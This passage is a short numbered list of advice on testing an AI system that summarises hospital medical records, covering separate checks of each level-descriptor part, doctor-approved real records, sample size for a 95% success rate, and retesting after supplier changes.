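2. Check separately each part of the level descriptor that the work depends on. A system can miss one part and still be at the level under the OECD's "most aspects" rule, and for medical records the missing part might be accuracy.
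3. Use real records from the hospital, and have the doctors who will rely on the summaries decide which ones they would accept.
4. Include enough different records to support the required success rate. For 95%, this means 59 in a row without a failure, or more if there are any failures.
5. Repeat the test when the supplier changes any part of the system, including parts that seem minor. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 points with no change to the model.
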